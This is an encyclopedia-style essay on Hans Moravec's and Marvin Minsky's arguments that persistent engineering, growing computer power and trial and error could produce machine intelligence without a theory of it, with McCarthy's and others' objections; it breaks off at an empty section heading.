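# Building machine intelligence by persistence, without understanding intelligence: the argument of Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky

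## What the argument says

According to the persistence argument, people who keep trying to build an intelligent machine will eventually succeed, even if they don't first work out what intelligence is or how it arises. "Intelligence" here means doing the things that people do by perceiving, planning and reasoning. Someone could accept every step of the argument without deciding whether such a machine would also have experiences.

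The argument is associated with Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. Moravec (born 1948) is a roboticist who earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 for work on a camera-equipped cart that drove very slowly through obstacle courses. He then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory and wrote two books about the future of machine minds, *Mind Children* and *Robot*. Minsky (1927–2016), a mathematician by training, joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958 and soon after founded its AI laboratory with John McCarthy. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 1969.

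In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) endorsed Moravec's suggestion that people think of future intelligent machines as their own "mind-children". That suggestion concerns how to regard the machines once they exist, and the two men agreed less about how to build them than the pairing of their names suggests.

### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Brains are physical systems, and they produce intelligence.
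2. Whatever a physical process has produced, engineers can in principle reproduce.
3. Engineers can reproduce intelligence by trial, by copying or by search, without a theory of it.
4. The effort that people put into the task, and the means they have for it, will continue to grow.
5. Therefore people will build machine intelligence.

This is a reconstruction, and Moravec and Minsky would not have signed the same lines of it.

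Moravec states most of the argument outright. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) wrote that his preferred route, robots that improve in small steps as computers get faster, "demands no great theories or insights", though he allowed that theories help. On premise 4, he expected in the same article that useful robots would attract competitors and investment, which would pay for better robots, and he thought that even the collapse of a civilization only delays technical progress. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) stated premise 3: "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice".

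Minsky is harder to fit to this argument. He held premise 1, which is more or less the title of his essay *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*. He also held something close to premise 2: in the 1994 article he argued that a working copy of a brain would need to reproduce each part's function only as far as it affects the other parts. He accepted premise 3 only in part. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, called it a "superstition" to believe that nobody can program a computer to do something without a precise formulation of what it is to do and how. But Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, wrote that the makers of intelligent machines "need better theories" of how to represent common-sense knowledge inside a computer. He saw building as a way to get those theories. When an interviewer for Discover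 asked whether artificial intelligence was the lens through which to study the mind, Minsky agreed, "through the lens of building a simulation".

He also did not expect growing computer power to settle the matter. Minsky (1984), in the *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, guessed that by the time anyone discovered how to write intelligent programs, the hardware to run them would already exist. He said that "most of the knowledge" was missing. He closed by asking when, if ever, the work would be finished, and answered only "Never say 'Never'," which is a much weaker claim than premise 5.

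The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which covers three methods, trial, copying and search. In trial, engineers build a variant, see how it does and keep what works. Moravec wanted the market to do much of the selecting, since profitable robots stay in production and become the starting point for the next design. Copying means recording the structure of a brain and running it as a simulation. In search, a computer generates candidates and scores them faster than any person could. All three methods need some knowledge to start. Trial and search need a test that separates better machines from worse ones, even when none of them is close to intelligent. For copying, Moravec asked for good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of a brain. Given those, he thought, the rest would be "merely instrumentally- and computationally-daunting work", though "merely" understates the difficulty.

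There is also a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. Growing effort reaches a goal only if the goal is a finite distance away and the effort grows enough to cover that distance. Moravec tried to measure the distance for hardware, and put personal computers at the end of the 1990s about a millionfold short of a human brain. A millionfold is about twenty doublings, so at one doubling every year or year and a half, computers would match the brain in twenty to thirty years. Nobody could measure the distance to the program in the same way.

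### Three meanings of "understanding"

People who argue about whether one can build intelligence "without understanding it" often mean different things by the word.

They may mean a *theory of intelligence*, a general account of what intelligence is and how it arises, good enough that an engineer could derive a design from it. With a comparable theory of bridges, an engineer can calculate before construction whether a bridge will carry a train, and can work out what to change if it won't. In 1982 Minsky judged the study of mind to be "nowhere near a clear and complete theory" of that kind.

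Moravec and Minsky may mean *knowledge of method*, which is knowing how to produce a working machine, whether or not one knows why it works. In his essay *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, Mark Halpern, a sceptic about thinking machines, gives the example of a programmer who wants a program that recognizes cats. The computer scans thousands of cat pictures, extracts features they share, and is then given a new batch in which only some of the pictures show cats. The program's weights, which are adjustable numbers, go up where they helped and down where they did not, and the cycle repeats. Anyone who can carry out these steps knows the method.

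Or they may mean *knowledge of mechanism*, which is knowing how a particular finished machine produces its behaviour. IBM's engineers knew this about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It searched through huge numbers of continuations, consulted stored openings and endgames, and scored positions with a formula its makers had tuned. Halpern's cat programmer lacks this knowledge. Halpern points out that, as far as the programmer can tell, the program might be responding to a single pixel in the upper right corner that happened to be lit in every cat picture it received.

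A short program in Minsky's 1967 essay shows how different these kinds of knowledge can be. The program, which Minsky credits to Newton, finds the square root of a number *x*. It starts with a guess *r*, divides *x* by *r*, and uses the average of the result and *r* as the new guess. It repeats this until the guess multiplied by itself is within 0.001 of *x*. For *x* = 2 and a first guess of 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, and the program stops after these three rounds.

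A child could follow every line, so the mechanism is in plain view, and the method is there for anyone to use. Neither explains why the guesses close in on the answer for every positive *x* and never wander off. That takes a piece of algebra:

new guess − √*x* = (*r* − √*x*)² / 2*r*

The new error is the old error squared, divided by twice the old guess. Once the error is small, squaring makes it much smaller, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles each round. One can use this formula to predict how long the program will take without running it. The program finds square roots even if nobody has done this analysis, but Minsky wrote that until someone does, one should regard it as "an expression of a useful but poorly understood idea".

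Premise 3 is that engineers can build an intelligent machine without a general theory of intelligence and without knowing how the finished machine works inside. They still need a method, and neither Moravec nor Minsky suggested otherwise. Copying a brain fits this premise a little awkwardly, because it requires knowing how single neurons work, though not how the whole brain works. Moravec expected that, in general, engineers would find working methods before they understood the mechanisms. He based this on a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems. Braitenberg's rule of "downhill synthesis and uphill analysis" holds that composing a circuit that behaves in a certain way is usually easier than explaining how an existing circuit does so.

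The distinction between method and mechanism also clarifies some of the replies. Halpern builds his case on a sentence that Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 about Charles Babbage's proposed calculating engine: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." The cat program follows this rule if "know how" refers to method, because the programmer knew how to order the training, but breaks it if "know how" refers to mechanism, because the programmer could not have written down what to look for. In *A.I. Gone Awry* (2006), Peter Kassan complained of brain modelling that "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." The first part of his complaint describes a lack of theory, which won't trouble anyone who accepts premise 3. The second describes a lack of method, which would prevent success for as long as it lasted.

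### Possible, feasible, likely, inevitable

The conclusion that people *will* build machine intelligence is much stronger than the claim that they could. Between the two lie several grades.

Something is *possible* if no law of nature or logic forbids it. It is *feasible* if people could do it with the money, machines and time they have. It is *likely* if they will probably do it, and *inevitable* if they will do it whatever else happens. A railway tunnel under the Bering Strait is possible and, at enormous expense, probably feasible, but that doesn't make it likely, and hardly anyone would call it inevitable.

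Premises 1 and 2 establish that machine intelligence is possible. If brains are physical and produce intelligence, then at least one kind of physical system can be intelligent, and nothing in principle stops engineers from making another. Premise 3 addresses feasibility only if one reads it as claiming that trial, copying or search is practical with the time and resources available. Minsky drew this distinction in 1982, when he wrote that everyone knows trying enough things at random will eventually do anything, but that it might take "a million billion trillion years", like monkeys at typewriters.

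Suppose a machine has to find one particular phrase of 20 characters, using 26 letters and a space. There are 27²⁰ possible strings, about 4 × 10²⁸, so a machine that tried a billion random strings every second would need, on average, more than a trillion years. If the machine is told after each attempt how many characters are in the right place, it can change one character at a time, keep every change that raises the score, and finish in about five hundred tries at most. A person could do that with pencil and paper in an afternoon. The feedback on partial success alone makes the search practical, and the machine still needs no theory of the phrase.

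Premise 3 assumes that the search for intelligence offers such a signal, but whether it does is a question of fact. Minsky described programs that use one as feeling their way uphill in the dark by always stepping upwards. Their usual problem, he said, is that they get stuck on small peaks and never find the mountain. Moravec thought the history of animal brains supplied a path with no such dead end, because every ancestor between the first vertebrates and humans was good enough to survive in its own time.

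Even on the most favourable reading, premises 1 to 3 show only that machine intelligence is feasible, because they don't cover what people will do. A society could accept all three and still never build the machine because it lost interest, banned the project or ran out of money. To conclude that machine intelligence is likely, one also needs premise 4 and some estimate of the chance that a continued effort would succeed. To conclude that it is inevitable, one must further assume that no setback is permanent and that the chance of success does not dwindle as the easy ideas run out. Moravec's wording is sometimes more careful than his conclusion. Comparing the robot programs of his day to puddles, he wrote that "if we keep pouring, the puddles will surely become deeper". This means that the programs will improve, which they could do for a long time without becoming intelligent.

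None of the four grades includes a date. The physicist David Deutsch is stricter than most about separating whether machine intelligence will come from when. He uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a machine with the full range of human thought. According to *Knowledge Creation and AI*, a summary of one of his talks from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he called AGI "inevitable but very hard" and saw no sign that it was imminent. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he rejects the views of two camps, one that thought AGI impossible and one that thought it imminent.

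Minsky, by contrast, did once set a date. In 1967, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest science had ever taken on. Kassan, who counted Moravec among the forecasters and mocked the field's "belief in inevitability", based much of his case on fifty years of failed promises. Those years are strong evidence against Minsky's forecast, but much weaker evidence against Deutsch, who had said the problem was very hard and had named no year.

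## Moravec: computing power and small steps in place of theory

For thirty years Moravec predicted when machines would become intelligent, basing most of his predictions on the price of computers. The habit grew out of his work as a graduate student at Stanford in the early 1970s, when he was writing programs that judged distance by comparing television pictures taken from slightly different positions. The laboratory's PDP-10, a large shared computer, was too slow to run them at a useful speed, even though judging distance is only a small part of what a brain does.

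Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that this put him at odds with the orthodoxy in AI and with his own adviser, John McCarthy, who had by then moved from MIT to Stanford. McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a later version, from 1978, that called for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project.

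### Power as a substitute for insight

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared AI with the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. He called building an aircraft with a weak engine "heartbreakingly difficult", citing Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but said a shingle will fly if the engine is strong enough. He thought engineers make the best progress on lift and turbulence once they have bad aeroplanes to learn from, and he expected bad AI programs on fast computers to help researchers develop the theory of AI in the same way.

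In a passage on design, Moravec gave a reason why computing power should make up for missing theory, which the analogy leaves unexplained. Suppose a designer wants the best possible assembly of a set of components. The number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of components, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. But the designer can work in stages, making small subassemblies and joining them into larger units. The effort then grows exponentially only with the size of each stage, and roughly in proportion to the number of stages.

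For example, a device with 20 components and ten options for each has 10²⁰ possible designs. If the designer splits it into four groups of five, each group has 10⁵ designs, which makes 400,000 to test, plus perhaps 10,000 ways of fitting the groups together. Moravec said the result will probably use more components than the best design and run less efficiently. With enough computing power, a designer can accept that inefficiency and build in stages a device too complex to design all at once.

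Moravec did not say how the designer knows where to divide the device, or how to recognize a good subassembly before the whole device works. Vision had plausible pieces, such as programs that find edges, but it was much less clear what the pieces of common-sense reasoning were.

In the last part of the essay, titled "Bombast", Moravec complained that many influential people wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. They wanted to find the laws of intelligence first, and saw building the machines as an easy afterthought. He thought the problems were "essentially engineering ones of scale and complexity", which people could solve by steady improvement and an occasional insight into a sub-problem. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Goddard and von Braun had first looked for universal laws of rocket construction. The example is slightly unfair, since both men had Newton's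 mechanics to work with.

Moravec estimated the shortage of computing power in two ways, one of which began with vision. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, and he estimated that the visual part of the brain is a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on a picture. Matching it would require 10,000 operations a second, each on a picture of a million points. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He then allowed that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and lowered his estimate to the power of 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

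Moravec based his other estimate on switching. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 trillion bits a second. The maximum for a PDP-10 was about ten million. The ratio is four million, which he called "about a million".

The cost of an electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950, and Moravec expected it to fall faster as microprocessors reached the mass market. In 1976 a million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. By 1986, he thought, the same sum would buy the equivalent of a million of them, "putting human equivalence within reach". Much of the rest of the essay is a design for a network through which a million processors could exchange messages.

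### The retina calculation

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the estimate, starting from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because biologists knew roughly what it computes, and roboticists had written programs that compute similar things. He measured computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction is a very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers.

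In the 2000 article *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec set out the calculation like this. The retina reports on about a million regions of the image, about ten times a second, and each report says whether there is an edge or a movement there. A well-written vision program needs a few hundred instructions to make one such detection. Even at only 100 instructions, the total is

1,000,000 regions × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1,000 million instructions per second

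or 1,000 MIPS. At a few hundred it is "over 1,000 MIPS", as he put it.

He then scaled up by weight, and put a gram of nervous tissue, about as much as a rat's brain, at 50,000 MIPS. He didn't show this step, but one can recover it from the dimensions he gave. A disc two centimetres across and a tenth of a millimetre thick has a volume of about 0.03 cubic centimetres and weighs about 0.03 grams. If that disc does the work of 1,500 MIPS, a gram does the work of 50,000. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams, so

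50,000 MIPS per gram × 1,500 grams = 75 million MIPS

which he rounded up to "almost 100 million", or 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, had reached the same round number more directly, by taking 1,000 MIPS for the retina and multiplying by 100,000 for the larger volume of the brain.

All of this assumes that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina. Moravec himself called the extrapolation "risky". Anders Sandberg challenged it in the *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER* (1998), an exchange the journal published with Moravec's paper. Sandberg wrote that the retina is a flat, regular and highly optimized structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. The brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina if one counts neurons instead of measuring volume. Sandberg also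 counted the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, which gave ten billion MIPS for the brain, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec defended using volume by arguing that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, with the same materials and energy. He admitted that the retina might be unusually dense or unusually constrained, and that he couldn't tell which. Defensible estimates of the brain's computing power therefore ranged from about a million MIPS to ten billion. At one doubling a year, computers cross that ten-thousandfold range in a little over thirteen years, so even a very bad estimate of the brain need not ruin a forecast of this kind as long as the price trend holds.

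In the 1998 paper Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions on each position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human brain. Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played at about the same strength, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured how much of his brain Kasparov used for chess, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

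### How the dates moved

| Written | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | Hardware expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| 1976 | about 1 trillion | A million dollars' worth of small processors | about 1986 |
| 1978 | about 1 trillion | A $10 million general-purpose computer | by the 21st century |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
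| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | before 2030 |

The 1978 row comes from Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. The estimate went up tenfold when Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, switched to the retina and scaled up by neuron count. It went up tenfold again a decade later when he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than retinal ones.

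Moravec's predicted date moved later mostly because he raised his estimate of the computing power needed and lowered the price he was prepared to wait for. His view of the hardware trend hardly changed. Between 1974 and 1998, the power he asked for rose a hundredfold. He had also given up hope of an Apollo programme for AI, so he was now waiting for the hardware to cost a thousand dollars rather than a few billion, a factor of about three million. In 1974 he had found that transistor prices were falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the two changes together add about 42 years, which moves the date from 1984 to 2026.

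Moravec had to change his view of software. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) rewrote the raw-power essay for a wider audience. He revised the article in 1978, and the magazine Analog published it in February 1979. Assuming that "software development keeps pace" with hardware, he predicted that machines that think as well as people would begin to appear within ten years, but they did not. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that exceeded ten trillion operations a second, the whole-brain figure from *Mind Children*. Supercomputers like it weren't available for robotics, though, and the self-navigating vehicles his company was building ran on about a billion operations a second, which he rated as the brainpower of a guppy.

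### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec predicted that intelligent machines were only a few decades off, so by the late 1990s he had to explain why half a century of research had produced so little. In the 1998 paper he answered that AI had "marked time" for thirty of those years. From 1960 to 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS to run on, less computing power than he thought an insect had.

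In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) blamed money for most of the lack of growth in AI researchers' computing power before about 1990. In the mid-1960s, when the United States was alarmed by the Soviet satellite Sputnik, AI groups used ten-million-dollar supercomputers. After the Vietnam War they made do with million-dollar machines, then with $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each time computers became ten times cheaper, the researchers had about a tenth as much to spend on each one. Meanwhile, the weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers. The falling cost of computing began to give AI researchers more power only around 1990, when machines had become about as cheap as anyone needed them to be. Power reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

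Habit also played a part. Early computers did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, so they looked enormously powerful. Moravec called this an illusion because people are terrible at arithmetic, with tens of billions of neurons processing only about one digit a second. He wrote that a brain surgically rewired into ten billion arithmetic circuits would outcompute those early machines a millionfold. The belief that 1 MIPS was plenty could survive among researchers who worked on reasoning, but not among those who worked on vision, because a single picture filled the computer's memory.

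Moravec's best evidence was the contrast between chess and the other fields. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for publicity, and chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s until one beat Kasparov. In the other fields, progress seemed to come when faster hardware did. Within a few years of 1990, programs were reading print, transcribing speech and steering vehicles across the country. In 1996 a theorem prover ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and settled a 60-year-old conjecture in algebra.

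The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced, pointing out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech precisely because these fields seemed to need fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to need more knowledge, so it was no surprise that the fields Moravec listed had improved with hardware. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could skim off the conscious surface of thought. He said that most human ability is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would help anyone acquire all that knowledge. Moravec never answered directly, though he agreed that larger systems would need far more data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

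Hanson also asked why, if progress depends on the computer that each researcher has, the field should not dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec first replied that even pooled AI budgets would not have bought and maintained a serious supercomputer, and that the parallel machines a few laboratories did receive were a disappointment. He had spent a sabbatical trying to fit his robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, when his desktop workstation gave 20. Confiscating the equipment of 99 per cent of AI laboratories would have given the remainder a hundredfold boost, worth about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson observed that, on Moravec's own logic, the exchange would still have been worthwhile.

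In a small model, Moravec assumed a thousand researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and each with a 100 MIPS computer that costs the same. He also assumed that the price of computing halves every year and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. That is a million times what each researcher starts with, so success comes after twenty halvings, in year 20. If the sponsors keep only 125 researchers and give each of them eight times the computing power, three fewer halvings are needed and the machine could be ready in year 17. With ten researchers and ten supercomputers, it could be ready in year 14.

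Moravec didn't believe the last figure. Ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time, he wrote, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This was a concession that progress depends on the number of attempts as well as on hardware, and, as Hanson told him, his model had no term for attempts. To complete the model, one would need to know how many trials the job takes, what resources each one needs, and how many successful trials a given mix of people and machines produces in a year. Moravec could offer only an upper limit on the number of trials, estimating that evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", counting the failures. He still maintained that, in the circumstances of 1998, computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

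### Robots in place of theory

Moravec planned to have the robot industry develop the software by trial and error, without relying on theory. According to the 2000 article, factory robots that follow fixed routes can run for years without a fault because their makers correct the most frequent failure, then the next most frequent, and so on down to very rare ones. Customers tested the results, sending back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but forgiving those that went six months between mistakes. The method had so far succeeded only on routes laid out in advance. Moravec wanted to extend it to robots that find their own way through unfamiliar buildings, which he thought 1,000 MIPS would allow, and then to vacuum cleaners and general household machines.

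Moravec expected four generations of what he called universal robots. He gave dates for them in *The Universal Robot* (1991) and added their computing power in 2000.

| What the robot adds | Comparable animal | Power (2000 article) | Dates (1991 article) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out programs for simple chores | Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | 2000–2010 |
| Learns from reward and punishment | Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | 2010–2020 |
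| Rehearses in a simulated world | Monkey | 5 million MIPS | 2020–2030 |
| Reasons abstractly | Human | 100 million MIPS | 2030–2040 |

In 1991 Moravec used the example of a robot that makes beef Stroganoff. A lizard-level robot follows its recipe program step by step, and if its elbow hits a cabinet while it chops, it will hit the cabinet every time. A mouse-level robot has numbered alternatives for each step, such as chopping with the left hand or the right. A collision lowers the number for the alternative the robot has just used, and a quick, clean job raises it, so after enough collisions the robot changes hands. A monkey-level robot first makes the dish many times in a simulation of the kitchen, so that the collisions happen only there. At the human level, engineers add the kind of reasoning program that conventional AI had been developing all along. Such programs work from tidy statements,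 for instance that a knife is on the counter, and the simulation would supply them.

Moravec's argument depends heavily on the simulation, which must represent how hard to turn a tap, what a cupboard probably contains, and what the person in the room wants. He expected that building it would take thousands of programmers, along with robots that gather experience, but he had no design for it.

For the pace of all this he looked to the history of animals. He took the largest nervous systems at various times in the past and set them beside the memory of large computers:

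| Nervous systems | Neurons | Computers | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms, 570 million years ago | a few hundred | 1940 | a few hundred |
| Early fish, 470 million years ago | 100,000 | 1955 | 100,000 |
| Amphibians, 370 million years ago | a few million | 1965 | millions |
| Small mammals, 220 million years ago | several hundred million | 1985 | 100 million |
| Apes, 30 million years ago | 20 billion | 2000 | tens of billions |

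Computers gained about as much power in a decade as nervous systems had gained in a hundred million years, so to Moravec technology seemed to be "re-evolving mind" at ten million times the original speed. He told the peer commentators that his four decades of robot development very roughly paralleled 400 million years of vertebrate evolution, the same ratio. In *Rise of the Robots*, he therefore expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after a cheap computer would be fast enough.

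Moravec said that pairing bits with neurons was arbitrary and that only the growth rates mattered. By his own 1998 estimate, a brain stores a byte in each of its 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. That is about 8,000 times the 100 billion bits he matched to the human brain. The larger problem is that the table compares only capacities. Natural selection tested what the growing nervous systems could do in each generation, whereas a computer's memory can grow a thousandfold while it runs the same payroll program. The comparison is decent evidence that computing capacity was growing, but very little evidence of how quickly anyone would learn to use it.

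Moravec also thought both records showed that progress recovers from every collapse, often faster than before. Classical learning survived the fall of Rome in the Islamic world, and birds and mammals "ran riot" after the dinosaurs died out. He argued that parts of a lost system tend to survive somewhere, and that new combinations of old parts set off the next burst of invention. These are good examples of recovery, but anyone who collects them is living after a recovery, so the record could hardly have looked different to them. He concluded that, "barring cataclysms", intelligent machines were "a near-term inevitability". That exception seems at odds with his view that progress recovers from every collapse, unless he meant only that a cataclysm would delay the machines.

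### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy identified several of these weaknesses in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a page of notes dated 29 May, seventeen days after the essay. He began by doubting the essay's conclusions, writing that there was "no guarantee" that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec thought necessary.

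Moravec never answered this objection. The retina calculation estimates how fast a brain-like program would have to run, but it doesn't help anyone find the program. Włodzisław Duch raised much the same objection in the 1998 commentary, saying that speed is only one necessary condition and that an intelligent machine also needs the right structure. Moravec replied that a mouse could not achieve human intelligence with a brain a thousand times smaller than ours. That is a reason to think that power is necessary, which Duch had already accepted. Moravec also granted to Hanson that if someone gave a few researchers 100 trillion operations a second overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

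McCarthy went on to claim that the computers of 1976, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". Moravec has a much stronger case on vision. Twenty-four years later, in *Ripples and Puddles*, he called the idea that existing hardware was sufficient "preposterous for sensing", since the raw data from eyes and ears alone would swamp the machine. He conceded more on reasoning. Engineers who imitate the brain neuron by neuron, he argued, need enormous computing power but little ingenuity, while those who imitate only its overall function need far less power but much cleverer programs. He allowed that the second approach might conceivably produce human-like programs that run on existing computers, after "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses", or that finding such programs might be beyond human ability. "We don't know," he wrote. This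 is the most careful version of the 1976 essay's idea, and it allows that McCarthy's claim could be true in principle even if it is impractical.

McCarthy and Moravec were closer on that practical question than the rest of the notes suggest. McCarthy conceded that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. Anyone who wanted results soon, by any method, could take this as a reason to buy computers.

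McCarthy objected to arguing for neural nets from the fact that animals have them. Animal minds evolved, he wrote, and "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". An engineer can use parts that no sequence of viable animals could have reached. McCarthy wondered whether he had misunderstood Moravec, and he probably had, because Moravec's passage mainly compares neurons with hormones as a way of sending signals inside an animal. In a new passage in the Analog article, Moravec asserts the converse, that designing something as good as what nature has evolved "is not an impossibly difficult task". This is compatible with McCarthy's statement, so it doesn't answer him. Moravec added that we should not expect to find anything in biology too difficult for our technology to build, which was plainly false in 1978, when no one could build a bee. He later agreed with McCarthy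 about neural nets, telling the commentators in 1998 that more specialized methods seemed "much superior for robots".

McCarthy also remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps even on organisms that did not yet reproduce sexually. Moravec took account of this, though McCarthy's note may not have been the reason. In *The Endless Frontier* he counted 300 million years from the first neuron to worms, about as long again to simple vertebrates, and 300 million more to humans. He matched these stages with electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, and so projected truly smart machines by 2010.

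In several notes about animals, McCarthy wanted evidence that squid use their light displays to communicate, called the speculation about battles of wits between squid and sperm whales "far out", and insisted that modern man probably is the most intelligent animal individually, where Moravec had written "probably not". The Analog version changed this to "perhaps not" and kept the discussion of whales and squid.

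Moravec made a more important change to his forecast. In the essay, he had written that the existence of several intelligent species should give us confidence that we could produce intelligence too "in short order". In the 1978 article, he changed this to "in a time span similar to that of other technological accomplishments". But he kept, word for word, the sentence that McCarthy had attacked most bluntly. It claimed that there are "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which McCarthy called "simply false". Moravec had a case for chess, because a program that searches far enough ahead will play well. But he named no such solution for common sense or for understanding a scene in either version.

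McCarthy proposed a way to settle the matter for vision. If the brute-force solution existed, Moravec could run it on a single picture over a weekend and show everyone that the machine had seen what was there. By Moravec's figures, seeing a picture takes about a thousand simple operations at 160 seconds each. That is 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, on the old PDP-10, and about nine hours on the laboratory's newer model. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

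He never produced such a demonstration, but a paragraph in the Analog article about his own work on the cart contains the beginnings of a reply. Each picture took several minutes to process, and he often had to run tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change to the program had helped. At McCarthy's 160,000 seconds a picture, a test on thirty pictures would take eight weeks. That would allow only six or seven trials a year, too few to improve a program by trial and error. This is a good argument that fast computers would help researchers find the program, but it also implies that nobody had the program in 1976.

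## Minsky: many mechanisms and no single principle

Minsky tried building a learning machine before anyone could explain learning, and the results discouraged him. Before finishing his doctorate in 1954, he designed a device with about 400 vacuum tubes in which randomly connected artificial nerve cells passed signals to one another. Forty magnetic clutches adjusted the chance that each connection would transmit, so the machine's behaviour changed with experience. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) recalled that it could simulate a rat learning its way through a maze. But it took longer on harder problems, a larger network sometimes made things worse, and on some problems it seemed not to learn. He began to work "from the top down" instead, asking what methods a problem-solver needs and then programming them.

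Minsky's 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* surveyed the methods researchers had found so far. He noted that there was no generally accepted theory of intelligence, but he didn't propose to wait for one. He wrote that people who don't know how to solve a problem can still program a machine to search through possible answers, as long as the machine can test whether an answer is right.

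There are usually far too many possible answers to search. Minsky put the number of move choices at about 10⁴⁰ for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess. He remarked that even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy, running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to search the whole of chess. With 10⁷⁰ particles each taking 10²⁴ steps a second, the search would take 10²⁶ seconds, or about three billion billion years. Fifteen years before Moravec's essay on raw power, Minsky concluded that better hardware alone would not solve every problem.

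Most of the survey therefore concerns ways to shrink the search, for instance by recognizing what kind of problem it is, learning from earlier attempts, or planning. The simplest way is to make small changes and keep whatever helps. Minsky liked this method because it takes little work, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of things the machine can adjust. But he thought that on difficult problems most small changes make no difference and a few make an enormous one, so the machine has little to guide its next change. He doubted that "any one simple mechanism" would produce an efficient, general problem-solver, and expected that an intelligent machine would need many different ones. He held that opinion for the rest of his life, and it explains most of what he wrote for and against the persistence argument.

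### Doing without the details

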